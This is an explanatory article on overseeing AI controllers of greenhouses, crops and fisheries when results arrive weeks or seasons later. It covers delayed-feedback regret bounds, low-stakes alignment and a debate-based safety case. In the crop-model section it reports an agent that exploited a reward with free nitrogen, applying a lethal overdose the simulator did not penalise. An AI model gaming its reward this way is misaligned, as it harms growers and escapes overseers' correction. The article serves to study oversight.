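# Overseeing AI controllers whose results arrive weeks or seasons later

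## Why late results make an AI controller hard to oversee

A controller is a system that repeatedly observes a process and chooses actions on it. Examples include a thermostat and software that sets the temperature of a greenhouse, picks a drug dose or proposes a fishing quota. Engineers may program a controller by hand, train it on data, or build it around a language model that reads measurements and issues commands. Every controller follows a policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action. The people who are responsible for the process, such as a grower, a doctor or a fisheries agency, oversee the controller by deciding whether to trust it, correct it or switch it off. They normally decide by looking at results, which is difficult when the results come weeks, months or years after the actions.

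### The control loop

A controller that waters one maize field might read a soil-moisture probe and a weather forecast every Monday, then set an amount of water. The soil and plants respond during the week, and the next Monday the controller reads the probe again and adjusts the amount. This cycle of observing, acting, waiting and correcting is the control loop, and for soil moisture it takes seven days. If last week's amount was too small, the probe shows dry soil and the controller can make up for it this week.

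The final outcome is the result people care about, which in this example is the yield at harvest, 20 weeks after planting. The lag is the time between an action and when someone can observe its result. A controller can hold the soil exactly at its moisture target every week, but if the target is wrong for that soil or variety, nobody finds out until autumn.

A late result also makes it hard to tell what went wrong. A field's final yield depends on 20 waterings as well as the seed, the fertiliser and the weather. Working out which of many earlier actions caused a later result is called credit assignment. A low yield could come from one dry week in July or from slight overwatering all summer, and the yield alone is not enough to tell which. Delays also cause problems within the controller. Training methods often discount later rewards, which matters for fertiliser policies, and a controller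 that reacts to stale measurements can cause oscillations, as in the dosing of anaemia drugs.

### Three parts of the delay

The delay that matters to an overseer has three parts: the time until the effect occurs, the time until someone can tell the effect from noise, and the time needed to correct the controller. The wait therefore continues after harvest day. Economists met the same problem in government policy. Milton Friedman, quoted in *Fiscal-Monetary Activism: Some Analytical Issues*, distinguished the lag between the need for action and its recognition, the lag between recognition and action, and the lag between action and its effects.

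The time needed to tell an effect from noise is the easiest part of the delay to forget, and it can be by far the longest. Suppose a new watering policy changes the yield by δ tonnes per hectare on average, and the difference in yield between the new and old policies varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 8 × (σ/δ)² seasons to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. If the average change is as large as σ, that is about eight seasons. If it is half as large, the trial needs about 32.

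Cusser, Bahlai and colleagues compared ploughed and unploughed plots in Michigan over 29 years in *Long-term research avoids spurious and misleading trends in sustainability attributes of no-till*. The unploughed plots yielded 0.68 tonnes more maize per hectare on average, but the yearly difference ranged from 3.57 tonnes less (1999) to 2.91 tonnes more (2008). It took at least 15 years of yield data to show a pattern consistent with the full record. When the researchers cut the record into shorter windows, as if each were a separate study, more than 20% of the windows showed statistically significant but misleading trends. An overseer who stopped or expanded a policy after three or four harvests could easily have acted on one of these misleading trends.

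Late results make an AI controller hard to oversee partly because of biological variability: organisms, seasons and sites respond differently to the same action. Wild populations are also hard to count. *Minimum time required to detect population trends* (2018) examined 822 vertebrate populations and found that 72% of the time series needed at least ten years of continuous monitoring to detect a trend. In one dolphin population that whale-watching boats visit, the estimated rate of change was 1.8% a year. According to *Population ecology and the management of whale watching operations*, detecting a decline at that rate would take 12 to 15 years of annual surveys, and by then about a fifth of the animals would be gone.

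Correcting a fault also takes time. Someone has to diagnose it, collect relevant data, retrain or reprogram the controller, test the new version and install it everywhere the old one runs. On a farm, a fix that is ready two weeks after planting may have to wait months for the next crop.

### Decisions in the pipeline

While the overseer waits, the controller keeps acting. The actions already taken whose results nobody yet knows are the decisions in the pipeline, and counting them is simple. If every result takes a time L to arrive, a decision is still open when the controller made it less than L ago. At a rate of r decisions per week, the number of open decisions is therefore

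N = r × L.

Put the watering controller in charge of 400 fields, all planted in the same week. It makes one decision per field per week, so r is 400, and the first yields come after 20 weeks. That gives 400 × 20 = 8,000 decisions before the farm knows a single yield. (With staggered plantings, some fields would always be near harvest. The average wait would be about ten weeks and the pipeline would hold steady near 4,000.)

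The same multiplication gives the number of decisions made under a fault before it is corrected. If the fault is large enough to show clearly after three harvests, the farm has by then made 24,000 watering decisions under the faulty policy. If the corrected version misses the next planting, another 8,000 follow, for a total of 32,000. A person reviewing one decision a minute would need more than 500 hours to check them all, and still couldn't tell from the review alone which ones were bad.

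The 8,000 decisions also share a source. If 400 farmers each watered by their own judgement, some would overwater and some would underwater, and much of the error would cancel across the region. A single policy makes the same mistake wherever it meets the same conditions. Give each field's error a standard deviation of σ and let c be the correlation between any two fields. The average error over n fields then has a standard deviation of

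σ × √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n).

With 400 independent fields (c = 0), the standard error of the average is σ/20. With a correlation of 0.25, it rises to about σ/2, roughly what four independent fields would give.

When fields share a policy, one correction repairs all of them at once, but there is no comparison to show that a correction is needed. If all 400 fields run the same policy through the same summer, a bad harvest could mean a bad policy or a bad year. Keeping some fields on the old policy would help to separate the two, but the farmer may believe that policy is worse.

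### What delay costs a learning controller

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) gives bounds on how much late feedback increases a learner's regret, which is the reward the best fixed strategy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. Delay adds to the regret in a stochastic environment, where outcomes are random draws from a distribution that never changes, but multiplies it in an adversarial one. "Adversarial" here means that the bound must hold for any sequence of outcomes, including one that drifts or reverses.

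Suppose the software chooses between two season-long watering schedules for each field. When it picks a schedule for the 400th field, the results from the first 399 are still missing. Joulani and colleagues use G* for the largest number of results missing at any one time, which is the same quantity as the pipeline.

In the stochastic case, the extra regret is at most the shortfall of the worse schedule times the number of outstanding results for it, or at most 399 shortfalls. This is about the loss from using the wrong schedule everywhere for one season. The farm incurs it only once, however many seasons follow, because in an unchanging environment an old result for a schedule is as informative as a new one. The algorithm can keep results in a queue and use them whenever they arrive.

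In the adversarial case, old results may no longer apply. Joulani and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts a fresh copy of the learner whenever every existing copy is waiting for feedback. The farm ends up with 400 copies, each learning from one choice in 400. Without delay, a learner typically has a regret bound proportional to √n after n choices. With delay, the bound becomes 400 × √(n/400), or 20√n, so the loss is up to twenty times as large and keeps growing as the farm makes more choices.

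The 2013 paper had no matching lower bounds for the "bandit" setting, where a learner sees only the result of the option it chose, as on a farm. Its multiplicative penalty in the adversarial case might therefore have reflected a weak algorithm, and to some extent it did. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) describes how later work turned that penalty into a separate term, √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. Both penalties are now additive in the bandit setting, but D rises with every decision, while the stochastic penalty depends only on the largest number of missing observations. In practice, delay still adds a fixed penalty in a stable process and a growing one in a changing process.

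An early measurement can reduce the penalty from delay if its relation to the final result stays fixed. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) models an action that immediately leads to a visible state, such as the result of a health check-up soon after a treatment. That state determines a loss that arrives d rounds later. If the relation between state and loss is random but fixed, the regret with K actions over T rounds grows as √((K + min(S, d))T), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of possible states. With five states and a delay of 100 rounds, the term added to K is 5 instead of 100. If the relation can change arbitrarily, seeing the early state doesn't improve the worst-case regret.

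Real farms and fisheries probably fall somewhere between the two environments, since weather varies around an average while climates shift and pests adapt. They also violate assumptions that make the bounds favorable. The stochastic result requires independent outcomes, but 400 fields with the same weather don't have them. It also assumes each choice has its own result, so it doesn't address how to determine what each of 20 waterings contributed to a shared result.

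### Low-stakes alignment and the premise that lag breaks

Paul Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021) makes a related argument about when ordinary correction is enough to align an AI system, meaning to get it to act as its developers and users intend. Correction is enough when no small number of decisions matters much, and people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly, they keep training it on what it actually does, and its behaviour changes before the harm becomes irreversible. They don't have to foresee every tricky case, but they still need a training objective that scores decisions correctly.

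Christiano formalizes this with two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that any single decision can change expected utility. The second, k, is the latency, meaning the number of decisions between the newest training data and the decision the trained system has to make. The aim is for total utility over T decisions to be within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve, so that the shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. This bound is meaningful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake.

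On the 400-field farm, suppose one bad watering can reduce a field's crop by at most a twentieth. If the farm could score each watering correctly within a week and retrain at once, k would be 400 and ρk would be 20 fields' worth of crop, or 5% of the harvest. If it has to wait for the yields, k is at least 8,000 and ρk is at least 400 fields' worth, the entire harvest. The possible harm from each watering is equally small in both cases, but waiting for the yields breaks the assumption that correction comes quickly relative to the rate at which errors add up.

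Christiano concedes that the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years, and proposes a weaker goal of doing as well as the aligned system in subjective expectation, though not necessarily in every possible course of events. Christiano thinks this leaves the basic picture intact. That is defensible if someone can estimate a decision's value well when it is made, because retraining can then use the estimates and k stays small. But oversight then depends on how accurate those estimates are. An overseer of a slow process can either wait for the true result while more decisions accumulate without feedback, or train on a stand-in and accept its errors.

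Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) take the second course in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent confined to an offline datacentre is safe. Two AI systems debate whether each of the agent's answers and actions is right, and a simulated human judge decides the winner. The agent retrains on these verdicts every k steps, without waiting to see how the research turns out. The argument depends on a suitable retraining latency, a way to update every copy of the model, and judges whose errors are mostly random, since only random errors average out in training. Buhl and colleagues say that the claim that behaviour stays stable fails in high-stakes settings, where even a few errors can do large harm.

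Guarantees about averages can also take a long time to become useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a rule that raises a control parameter when losses exceed a target and lowers it when they fall below the target. If losses arrive up to D rounds late, the bound on the average loss after t rounds worsens by D/(t + 1). With weekly rounds and a 20-week lag, that term is about 0.95 at week 20, on a scale where the worst loss is 1, so the bound gives the overseer almost no information. The term falls to 0.1 around week 200, after ten growing seasons.

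### What can stand in for the missing result

Overseers who cannot wait for results use four kinds of substitute, often in combination. The first is a simulator, a model that predicts how the process responds to actions. Developers use it to train or test a controller, and the difference between the controller's performance in the simulator and in the real process is called the sim-to-real gap. A digital twin is a simulator fitted to one particular greenhouse, patient or ecosystem and updated with its data. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (US National Academies, 2024) treats the two-way link as central, with data from the physical system updating the model and the model's predictions informing decisions about the system.

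A proxy is an earlier measurement used in place of the final outcome. For example, a grower might use leaf area in June as a proxy for yield in September. Medical researchers call proxies surrogate endpoints. *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* defines these as biomarkers or intermediate outcomes that replace direct measures of how a patient feels, functions or survives. One example it gives is antibody levels in vaccine trials.

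Another option is to use past records. A hospital or farm may have years of decisions whose results are already known, though people or older software made them under a different policy. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a new policy would have done.

The remaining substitute is process oversight, which means judging a controller by its actions, records and reasons before the results come in. For example, an agronomist might read the watering log in July and ask why field 212 got no water for three weeks.

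## Greenhouses run by algorithms from planting to harvest

In the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, teams compete to grow a crop in a real greenhouse using software they write. Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands has held the competition four times since 2018 at its greenhouses in Bleiswijk. Each team gets a 96-square-metre compartment equipped like a modern commercial greenhouse, and remotely controls the heating, ventilation, lighting, carbon dioxide and watering until the crop is finished. In *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*, Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no other published experiments that have tested autonomous control on full real-world data.

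### Cucumbers, cherry tomatoes and lettuce

In 2018 five teams grew cucumbers from August to December, while three commercial growers ran a sixth compartment by hand. *Remote control of greenhouse cucumber production with artificial intelligence* (Hemming, Righini and colleagues, 2020) reports that one team, Sonoma, did better overall than the growers. Its software gave the crop a lot of lamp light while monitoring for limits set by temperature and carbon dioxide. Another team, deep_greens, had a good first few weeks, but a connection fault in October cut its irrigation and its harvest never caught up. The teams could tell how they were doing before December, because picking began about three weeks after planting and the organisers told them their costs and the current prices every week.

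Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2020) report in *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* that Sonoma's net profit in the first edition was 17% higher than the growers' and its production 6% higher. The paper mainly covers the second edition, which ran from December 2019 to May 2020. All five teams made more money than the Dutch growers in the sixth compartment, though three did so only narrowly. Automatoes earned 6.86 euros per square metre and AiCU 6.27, while the other three teams earned between 3.19 and 3.59 and the growers 3.10. All five teams kept people in the decision loop, so the results can't show how the software would have done alone.

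The 2022 lettuce edition was the first to require full autonomy, according to Wageningen University & Research's *autonomous greenhouses 3rd edition*. A team called Koala won it. The experiment included two lettuce crops, so a team whose first crop failed could try again with the second.

### One crop and one attempt in 2024

The 2024 edition allowed no second attempt. The crop was a dwarf cherry tomato, which growers harvest all at once, so there was no early picking to show how the season was going. Six algorithms took part, five from outside teams and one, called the Reference, written by Maree and colleagues. No human growers ran a compartment this time, so the 2024 results can't be used to judge whether software beats them.

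The official rules, Wageningen University & Research's *4th International Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* (2024), allowed up to 25 teams into a qualifying round, in which control of a simulated greenhouse counted for 35% of the score. Teams developed their software on one simulator, which stayed open throughout. About every two weeks they got an hour on a second simulator with slightly different parameters. This tested whether a controller could cope with a greenhouse slightly different from the one it was developed on, but not whether it could cope with anything that both simulators left out. The five teams that qualified also received a climate simulator fitted to the real compartments and data from a preparatory crop grown the year before.

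The teams could test their software on the compartments from 15 August. Staff moved the young plants in on 3 September, and the teams had until 15 September to change their code. After that they had no access to it until harvest, which came 70 to 80 days after planting. They could never visit their compartments. The climate computer read the settings every five minutes, so over a 70-day crop the software had about 20,000 chances to change each of ten climate and watering settings before anyone weighed the harvest. The software also chose the plant spacing and the harvest day, and staff spaced and harvested the plants by hand.

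The teams could follow their crop on a public dashboard, which showed the last two days of data and running totals of energy use and cost. If they saw a catastrophic failure, they could ask for an intervention. The organisers would agree only if the whole crop was at risk (for example, because the irrigation had stopped or the screens never opened) or if something outside the team's control had interfered. The penalty for an intervention was 0.10 euros per pot at harvest, which Maree and colleagues leave out of the profits they report.

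### Why the densest crop won

All six algorithms made a profit. Team IDEAS, from Zhejiang University in China, earned almost twice as much as the runner-up.

| Algorithm | Ripe fruit (g per pot) | Gain (€ per pot) | Costs (€ per pot) | Average pots per m² | Days | Net profit (€ per m² per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS | 219 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 39.7 | 70 | 0.34 |
| MuGrow | 252 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 33.1 | 70 | 0.18 |
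| Trigger | 268 | 1.05 | 0.73 | 33.4 | 80 | 0.13 |
| Reference | 275 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 25.3 | 74 | 0.13 |
| Agrifusion | 258 | 1.09 | 0.72 | 25.0 | 78 | 0.12 |
| Tomatonuts | 283 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 23.0 | 80 | 0.04 |

The last column follows from the four before it:

net profit = (gain per pot − costs per pot) × pots per m² / days.

The gain is the price of a pot minus 0.75 euros for the seed, pot, soil and raising the young plant. For IDEAS, the formula gives (1.05 − 0.44) × 39.7 / 70, which is about 0.35 and matches the published 0.34 apart from rounding.

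The gains hardly differed, because the price of a pot stopped rising once it held 150 grams of ripe fruit and every crop was well past that. IDEAS came first with the lightest pots, and Tomatonuts came last with the heaviest. The teams' results differed because of how much they spent, how long they took and how many pots they fitted into a square metre. All crops started at 56 pots per square metre, and an algorithm could instruct staff to space them out to 42, 30 and finally 20. IDEAS kept its plants close together until 20 October, nearly seven weeks after planting.

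A rough calculation suggests that density accounts for the whole of IDEAS's lead over the Reference. IDEAS spent about 17.50 euros per square metre on its crop. If it had spread that over the Reference's 25.3 pots instead of 39.7, each pot would have cost 0.69 euros, and the profit would have been 0.13 euros per square metre per day, the same as the Reference's. (This assumes that the gain per pot and the spending per square metre stay as they were.)

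In Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025), Maree also names density as the winning factor, although the description of it as "almost twice as high" as most other teams' is generous, since the averages in the table put it at 1.2 to 1.7 times the others. Growers normally space pot plants out when the leaves begin to overlap, so the software made a choice an experienced grower might well have avoided. Maree and colleagues note that the result agrees with earlier research on tomato spacing, which makes it more credible than a result from one compartment alone.

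MuGrow used by far the most light and got the least fruit from each unit of it, possibly because carbon dioxide or water limited the plants' growth. Scaled up to a full year, its crop would yield 44 kilograms of tomatoes per square metre against 45 for IDEAS, but their profits differed widely.

### Six late harvests

All six crops were harvested too late. On 7 October, 22 October and 5 November, staff picked and weighed the fruit of six plants without telling the teams the results. After the experiment, Maree and colleagues interpolated linearly between these measurements and the final ones to calculate what each crop would have earned if harvested earlier. The best day was 5 to 11 days before the actual harvest. Harvesting then would have added 0.06 euros per square metre per day (17%) for IDEAS and 0.09 (50%) for MuGrow.

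The exact numbers are uncertain because they rest on small samples and assume that fruit ripens at a steady rate between samples. It is much more certain that the last days before harvest mostly added costs, because the pots held between 219 and 283 grams of ripe fruit at harvest, far more than the 150 grams above which extra weight earned nothing.

One of two explanations Maree and colleagues offer is that the teams may have harvested late on purpose, because the scoring penalised an early harvest more than a late one. A crop with less than a third of its fruit red was unsellable, with a price of zero. On the figures in the table, one extra day would have cut IDEAS's profit of 0.34 euros per square metre per day by a little under 0.01, while an unsellable crop would have turned it into a loss of about 0.67. Waiting another day was therefore worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an unsellable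 crop by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A team unsure how ripe its tomatoes were had good reason to wait. But caution alone does not easily explain why every team waited until more than 75% of the fruit was red, over twice the threshold.

The other explanation is that the algorithms couldn't measure ripeness well. The standard camera hung about 1.5 metres above the crop and pointed straight down, so leaves hid many of the lower fruit clusters, especially in a dense crop. Plant weight had been a usable guide to harvest time in the lettuce edition, but it isn't a guide to how much of a tomato plant's fruit is ripe. Maree and colleagues suggest adding crop models, other camera angles or plant sensors.

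These explanations are compatible, since the less a camera shows, the longer it makes sense to wait. Maree and colleagues couldn't separate them because the teams kept their code private. A log of each algorithm's ripeness estimates might have done so. An algorithm that put the crop at 80% red and still waited was following a cautious rule, whereas one that put the same crop at 40% had a measurement problem. An overseer could also have checked the logged estimates against a few hand-picked plants in early November, while there was still time to change the harvest date.

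### Three corrections by hand

People overruled the software three times. Team Trigger watered its plants according to the weight of the pots on a scale. The number of pots on the scale had to change with the plant spacing. The team had given instructions for this in advance, but the algorithm mishandled the change and stopped watering altogether, so the team stepped in. They didn't have to wait for the harvest to detect the fault, because it was visible in data that arrived every five minutes. The irrigation fault of 2018 had shown how much damage a short interruption could do.

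The other two corrections brought a harvest forward. Trigger did this because its image software was not handling the shades of red in the camera picture well. Tomatonuts moved its harvest about ten days earlier because the team feared that whiteflies would damage the fruit. The organisers' pest experts didn't think there were enough whiteflies to be a risk, but they allowed the change because the algorithm had no access to the pest counts. Even the new date was at least five days too late, so the correction was good although the reason for it was doubtful.

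Both crops still took 80 days, the longest of the six. If Tomatonuts had kept to the algorithm's own date, ten more days at the same daily cost would have cut its profit from 0.04 to about 0.01 euros per square metre per day. Without help, these two algorithms would therefore have been later than the delay of 5 to 11 days suggests, and all six made money partly because a person worried about whiteflies intervened. The penalty for intervening would also have cut Tomatonuts' profit to about 0.01, so under the official scoring the team gained almost nothing by correcting a real error.

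The software was otherwise reliable. It ran for more than two months without a crash, even though sensor data sometimes arrived late or not at all. One precaution was to write settings several days ahead, so that the climate computer could keep following them if the connection failed.

### What the profit figure left out

Net profit was itself a proxy. The market values these plants for their looks, but the organisers had no unambiguous way to measure ornamental value, so they set the price by the weight and dry matter of the ripe fruit. This probably helped IDEAS, whose plants had stretched as they competed for light. By 20 October they were so intertwined that staff struggled to move them apart. Near the end, plants in the other compartments sagged under the weight of their fruit, while those of IDEAS leaned on one another. Several compartments had plants with yellowing lower leaves and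 thin stems. These defects didn't lower anyone's profit, though they would matter to a shop selling pot plants.

The calculation also left out harvest labour, transport, insurance and changes in energy prices. A very dense crop that is awkward to handle might lose part of its advantage once handling costs are included.

The profit formula also left out pests and diseases. Under the Wageningen University & Research rules, net profit counted for 75% of the points, and the other 25% came from a separate task in which teams advised each week on biological pest control. Cameras counted insects on sticky traps, but people still searched the plants and made the decisions. Maree and colleagues say that plant health is hard to include because its effect on yield or profit is difficult to quantify. If an algorithm weakened its plants, this would have lowered its profit score only if the damage reached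 the fruit within 80 days. In a commercial greenhouse, pests could also spread to the next crop.

Despite the ban on changing code, people oversaw the greenhouse. Staff inspected it regularly and repaired equipment when they noticed a fault or when someone spotted an anomaly in the data. Maree and colleagues list these checks among the tasks that a fully autonomous greenhouse would still have to automate.

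### Replaying the 2020 season in a digital twin

A grower can't tell from the final profit which week's lighting was worth its cost. After the cherry-tomato crop of 2020, Hemming and colleagues used a digital twin that combined two existing models to work this out. KASPRO calculates the climate inside the greenhouse from the outside weather, the building, the equipment and the control settings. INTKAM uses that climate to calculate the crop's photosynthesis hour by hour. It subtracts the carbohydrates that the plants use in respiration and divides the rest among roots, stems, leaves and fruit, according to how fast each could grow. It then converts dry matter into fresh weight and estimates when each fruit is ready to pick. The combined model assumes that the plants have enough water and nutrients, and ignores pests and diseases.

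Once they had calibrated the model, Hemming and colleagues used it to rerun the season for each compartment with one thing changed. Extra carbon dioxide or a different temperature had little effect on profit, but extra light had a large effect. They then added two hours of lamp light a day, one week at a time. The added light raised net profit by about 0.10 euros per square metre around the tenth week after planting, in February or March. It lowered profit in the first weeks, because young plants with few fruits cannot use the additional carbohydrates. It also lowered profit towards the end of the season, when sunlight was plentiful and tomatoes were cheap.

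A search for the best lighting schedule showed that Automatoes, the winner, could have made another 1.40 euros of profit per square metre. AiCU, which had used the least lamp light, could have made another 3.60 euros, more than the growers' entire profit for the season.

This method assigns credit by simulation. Hemming and colleagues did not grow a crop under the improved schedules, so the 1.40 and 3.60 euros are predictions. They also changed the lighting without examining how it interacts with temperature or carbon dioxide. The simulated harvest followed the real one for most of the season but missed a surge in production in every compartment during the last two weeks.

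The likely cause was topping. In the second half of April, the teams had the plants' growing tips cut off so that the remaining fruit would ripen before the final harvest. INTKAM divides carbohydrates according to growth rates that apparently don't describe a topped plant, so its estimates are least trustworthy for the end of the season. If topped plants put more carbohydrate into their fruit than they do in the model, lamp light late in the season may have been worth more than it was in the simulation.

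The calibrated model ran after the harvest, so it could help plan the next crop but not save this one. During the season, it lacked the two-way link that the National Academies treat as central to a digital twin.

### How little one compartment can prove

In 2024 each algorithm controlled one compartment for one crop. A compartment can do well because of its algorithm, or because of its plants, sensors or position in the building. The organisers assigned the compartments at random, which was fair to the teams, but only repeating the trial can remove luck from the results.

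Suppose someone wants to compare two algorithms, and results under the same algorithm vary between compartments with a standard deviation of σ. To detect a true difference of δ as reliably as in the watering example (80% power, 5% significance), each algorithm needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

compartment-seasons, meaning one compartment for one crop. The factor is about twice the earlier 8 because σ here describes single compartments instead of the difference between two policies.

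The figures below are illustrative. They assume that σ is 15% of the average result, but the Challenge has never run one algorithm in enough compartments to measure σ.

| True difference | Compartment-seasons per algorithm | Successive crops, with three compartments per algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 392 | 131 |
| 5% | 141 | 47 |
| 10% | 35 | 12 |
| 17% | 12 | 4 |

Detecting a 5% difference between two algorithms takes about 141 compartment-seasons for each. With six compartments split evenly between them, that means 47 crops in a row, or nearly ten years of growing dwarf tomatoes. In 2020, the weakest team beat the growers by roughly 3%. If luck alone had decided the order of the six compartments that year, the growers would have had a one-in-six chance of coming last.

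Luck alone could explain even Sonoma's 17% lead in 2018, because Sonoma was the best of five teams. If five equally good teams have results with a standard deviation of 15%, the best will on average finish about 17% above their true average, because the largest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Sonoma may still have had the better method, and its heavy use of light is a plausible physical reason, but the profit figure by itself is not strong evidence for it.

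IDEAS's lead in 2024 is too large for 15% variation to explain, but profit probably varies by much more than 15% because it is a small difference between revenue and costs, which are both larger. For Tomatonuts, a 5% rise in costs would have removed about a third of the profit. The arithmetic of shared costs and the earlier spacing research therefore support dense planting more strongly than the ranking does.

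Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* page lists a fifth edition for 2026, but in September it still said only that details of the set-up would follow "soon". If the organisers again give each team one compartment and one crop, the challenge will add only one season of data from one compartment for each algorithm. A crop model can simulate hundreds of seasons in less time than a greenhouse needs for one, which is much of the appeal of training controllers by reinforcement learning on simulated crops.

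## Fertiliser and irrigation policies trained on crop models

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to get a higher reward next time, usually over a very large number of attempts. In *To Measure or Not*, Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025) trained a controller for fertilising winter wheat on 1.5 million weekly steps, or about 32,000 growing seasons, whereas a real field provides one season a year.

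Training a controller on thousands of fields at once would save time, but neighbouring fields share the same weather, and the controller's early attempts are close to random. Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025) warn in *WOFOSTGym* that such attempts can kill crops and degrade soil. Their software simulates a maize season in about a third of a second, so 32,000 seasons take about three hours. Training on simulated crops is a fairly old idea. The earliest nitrogen policy listed in *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* (Liu, Choi and Liu, 2025) dates from 1999.

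### What a crop model computes each day

WOFOST (World Food Studies) and DSSAT (Decision Support System for Agrotechnology Transfer) are two widely used crop models. Both simulate crop growth one day at a time, based on the weather, the soil, the crop variety and the farmer's actions that day.

In outline, the model first adds the day's warmth to a running total, which sets the development stage. On WOFOST's scale a crop emerges at 0, flowers at 1 and matures at 2. The model then works out how much light the leaves catch. A canopy with A square metres of leaf per square metre of ground intercepts roughly a fraction

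1 − e^(−kA)

of the sunlight, where k is often around 0.6. The rest of the growth calculation is much like that of the greenhouse model INTKAM, except that the plant grows more slowly when it is short of water or nitrogen, and the development stage sets how much of the growth goes into grain. The model also keeps accounts for the soil. Rain and irrigation add water, while evaporation, root uptake and drainage remove it. Fertiliser and decaying organic matter add nitrogen, while crop uptake and leaching (the washing of nitrate below the roots) remove it.

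Fertiliser raises soil nitrogen on the day the farmer applies it, but it affects yield only later. More nitrogen in April means more leaf in May, more light caught in June and more grain in July. The effect also levels off. With a light extinction coefficient (k) of 0.6, three square metres of leaf per square metre of ground catch 83% of the light and six catch 97%, so the last kilogram of nitrogen adds much less yield than the first. A simulator can run through a season quickly, but the controller still faces the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each dose contributed to the final yield.

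### A reward in dollars per hectare

To train a controller, a researcher has to specify what it observes (the state), what it can do (the actions) and what it gets paid for (the reward). Yang (2026), in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, does this for a 200-day maize season in DSSAT. The state is 25 numbers covering the date, weather, soil, crop and past management. Each day the controller picks one of five amounts of irrigation, from 0 to 24 mm, and one of five doses of nitrogen, from 0 to 160 kg per hectare. The reward for the day is

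−0.79 N − 1.1 W − w L, plus 0.158 Y if it is harvest day,

where N is the nitrogen applied in kilograms, W the irrigation in millimetres, L the nitrate leached and Y the yield in kilograms, all per hectare except W. The first, second and last weights are dollar prices for Florida maize, and w sets how heavily leaching counts. The controller therefore pays for its inputs every day and earns nothing until the end.

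The Florida benchmark is a fixed schedule that uses 360 kg of nitrogen and 394 mm of water and yields 10,772 kg of grain. It scores 984 dollars per hectare, counting grain at $0.158 per kg and subtracting $0.79 per kg of nitrogen and $1.10 per mm of water. Yang's best controller yields 12,449 kg with 200 kg of nitrogen and 298 mm of water, and the same calculation gives its published score of 1,482 with no deduction for leaching. The headline score apparently leaves out nitrate pollution, even though the reward function has a term for it.

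If the reward leaves out the price of nitrogen, a controller can learn to apply far too much of it. *CROPS* (2024) reports results for the same Florida maize from agents trained on different versions of the reward. One agent applied 19,920 kg of nitrogen per hectare and harvested 10,865 kg of grain, slightly more than the fixed schedule. Its scores are consistent with training on a reward in which nitrogen was free. On the version that ignores nitrogen, it scored 1,598, against 1,269 for the fixed schedule. The dose is about two kilograms of nitrogen per square metre, or more than four kilograms of urea, and the salt would kill real maize. The simulated crop was unharmed, so the agent was not penalised for the excess. Anyone who read the fertiliser log in the first weeks would have seen the overdose and switched the controller off.

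### Crediting a spring decision for an autumn harvest

A controller learns from its return, which is the sum of all later rewards. Most training methods multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, partly because the undiscounted sum of rewards over 200 days of weather and decisions is very noisy. A harvest reward that arrives after 200 daily steps keeps γ^200 of its weight, which is about 13% for γ = 0.99 and about 0.0035% for γ = 0.95.

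The controller pays for fertiliser when it applies it and has no later costs, so discounting the harvest income has the same effect as raising the fertiliser price. At Yang's prices, a kilogram of nitrogen pays for itself if it adds five kilograms of grain. With Yang's discount factor of 0.99, a kilogram applied on the first day has to add 37 kilograms to break even. With a factor of 0.95, it would have to add more than 140 tonnes. Even a controller that maximised the discounted return perfectly would therefore fertilise too little early in the season.

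The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor γ. Over the 47 weekly steps used by Baja and colleagues, a γ of 0.99 would discount the reward at harvest to 62% of its full value. They instead set γ to 1, which works because every simulated season ends on a fixed date.

The training method, like discounting, limits how far back credit reaches. Yang uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method in which a second network, the critic, predicts the return from each day's state. An action gets credit when the outcome on later days exceeds the critic's forecast, and each day of delay shrinks that credit by 5% on top of the discount. A surprise 30 days after the action therefore counts for 16%, and one 200 days later for almost nothing. A good early dose can still earn credit if the critic's forecast rises within the next week or two. The critic is in effect a learned proxy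 for the harvest, and its errors cause credit to be assigned to the wrong days.

Some researchers pay the reward earlier instead. Baja and colleagues reward each week's increase in grain weight, minus costs. Over T weeks the increases add up to the final yield:

(Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₂ − Y₁) + … + (Y_T − Y_T₋₁) = Y_T − Y₀.

With γ at 1, this total equals a single reward at harvest, so the best policy stays the same. A lower γ would favour grain that forms early. But weekly rewards shorten the wait less than they seem to, because wheat forms its grain after flowering, so a dose in March still brings no reward until about June.

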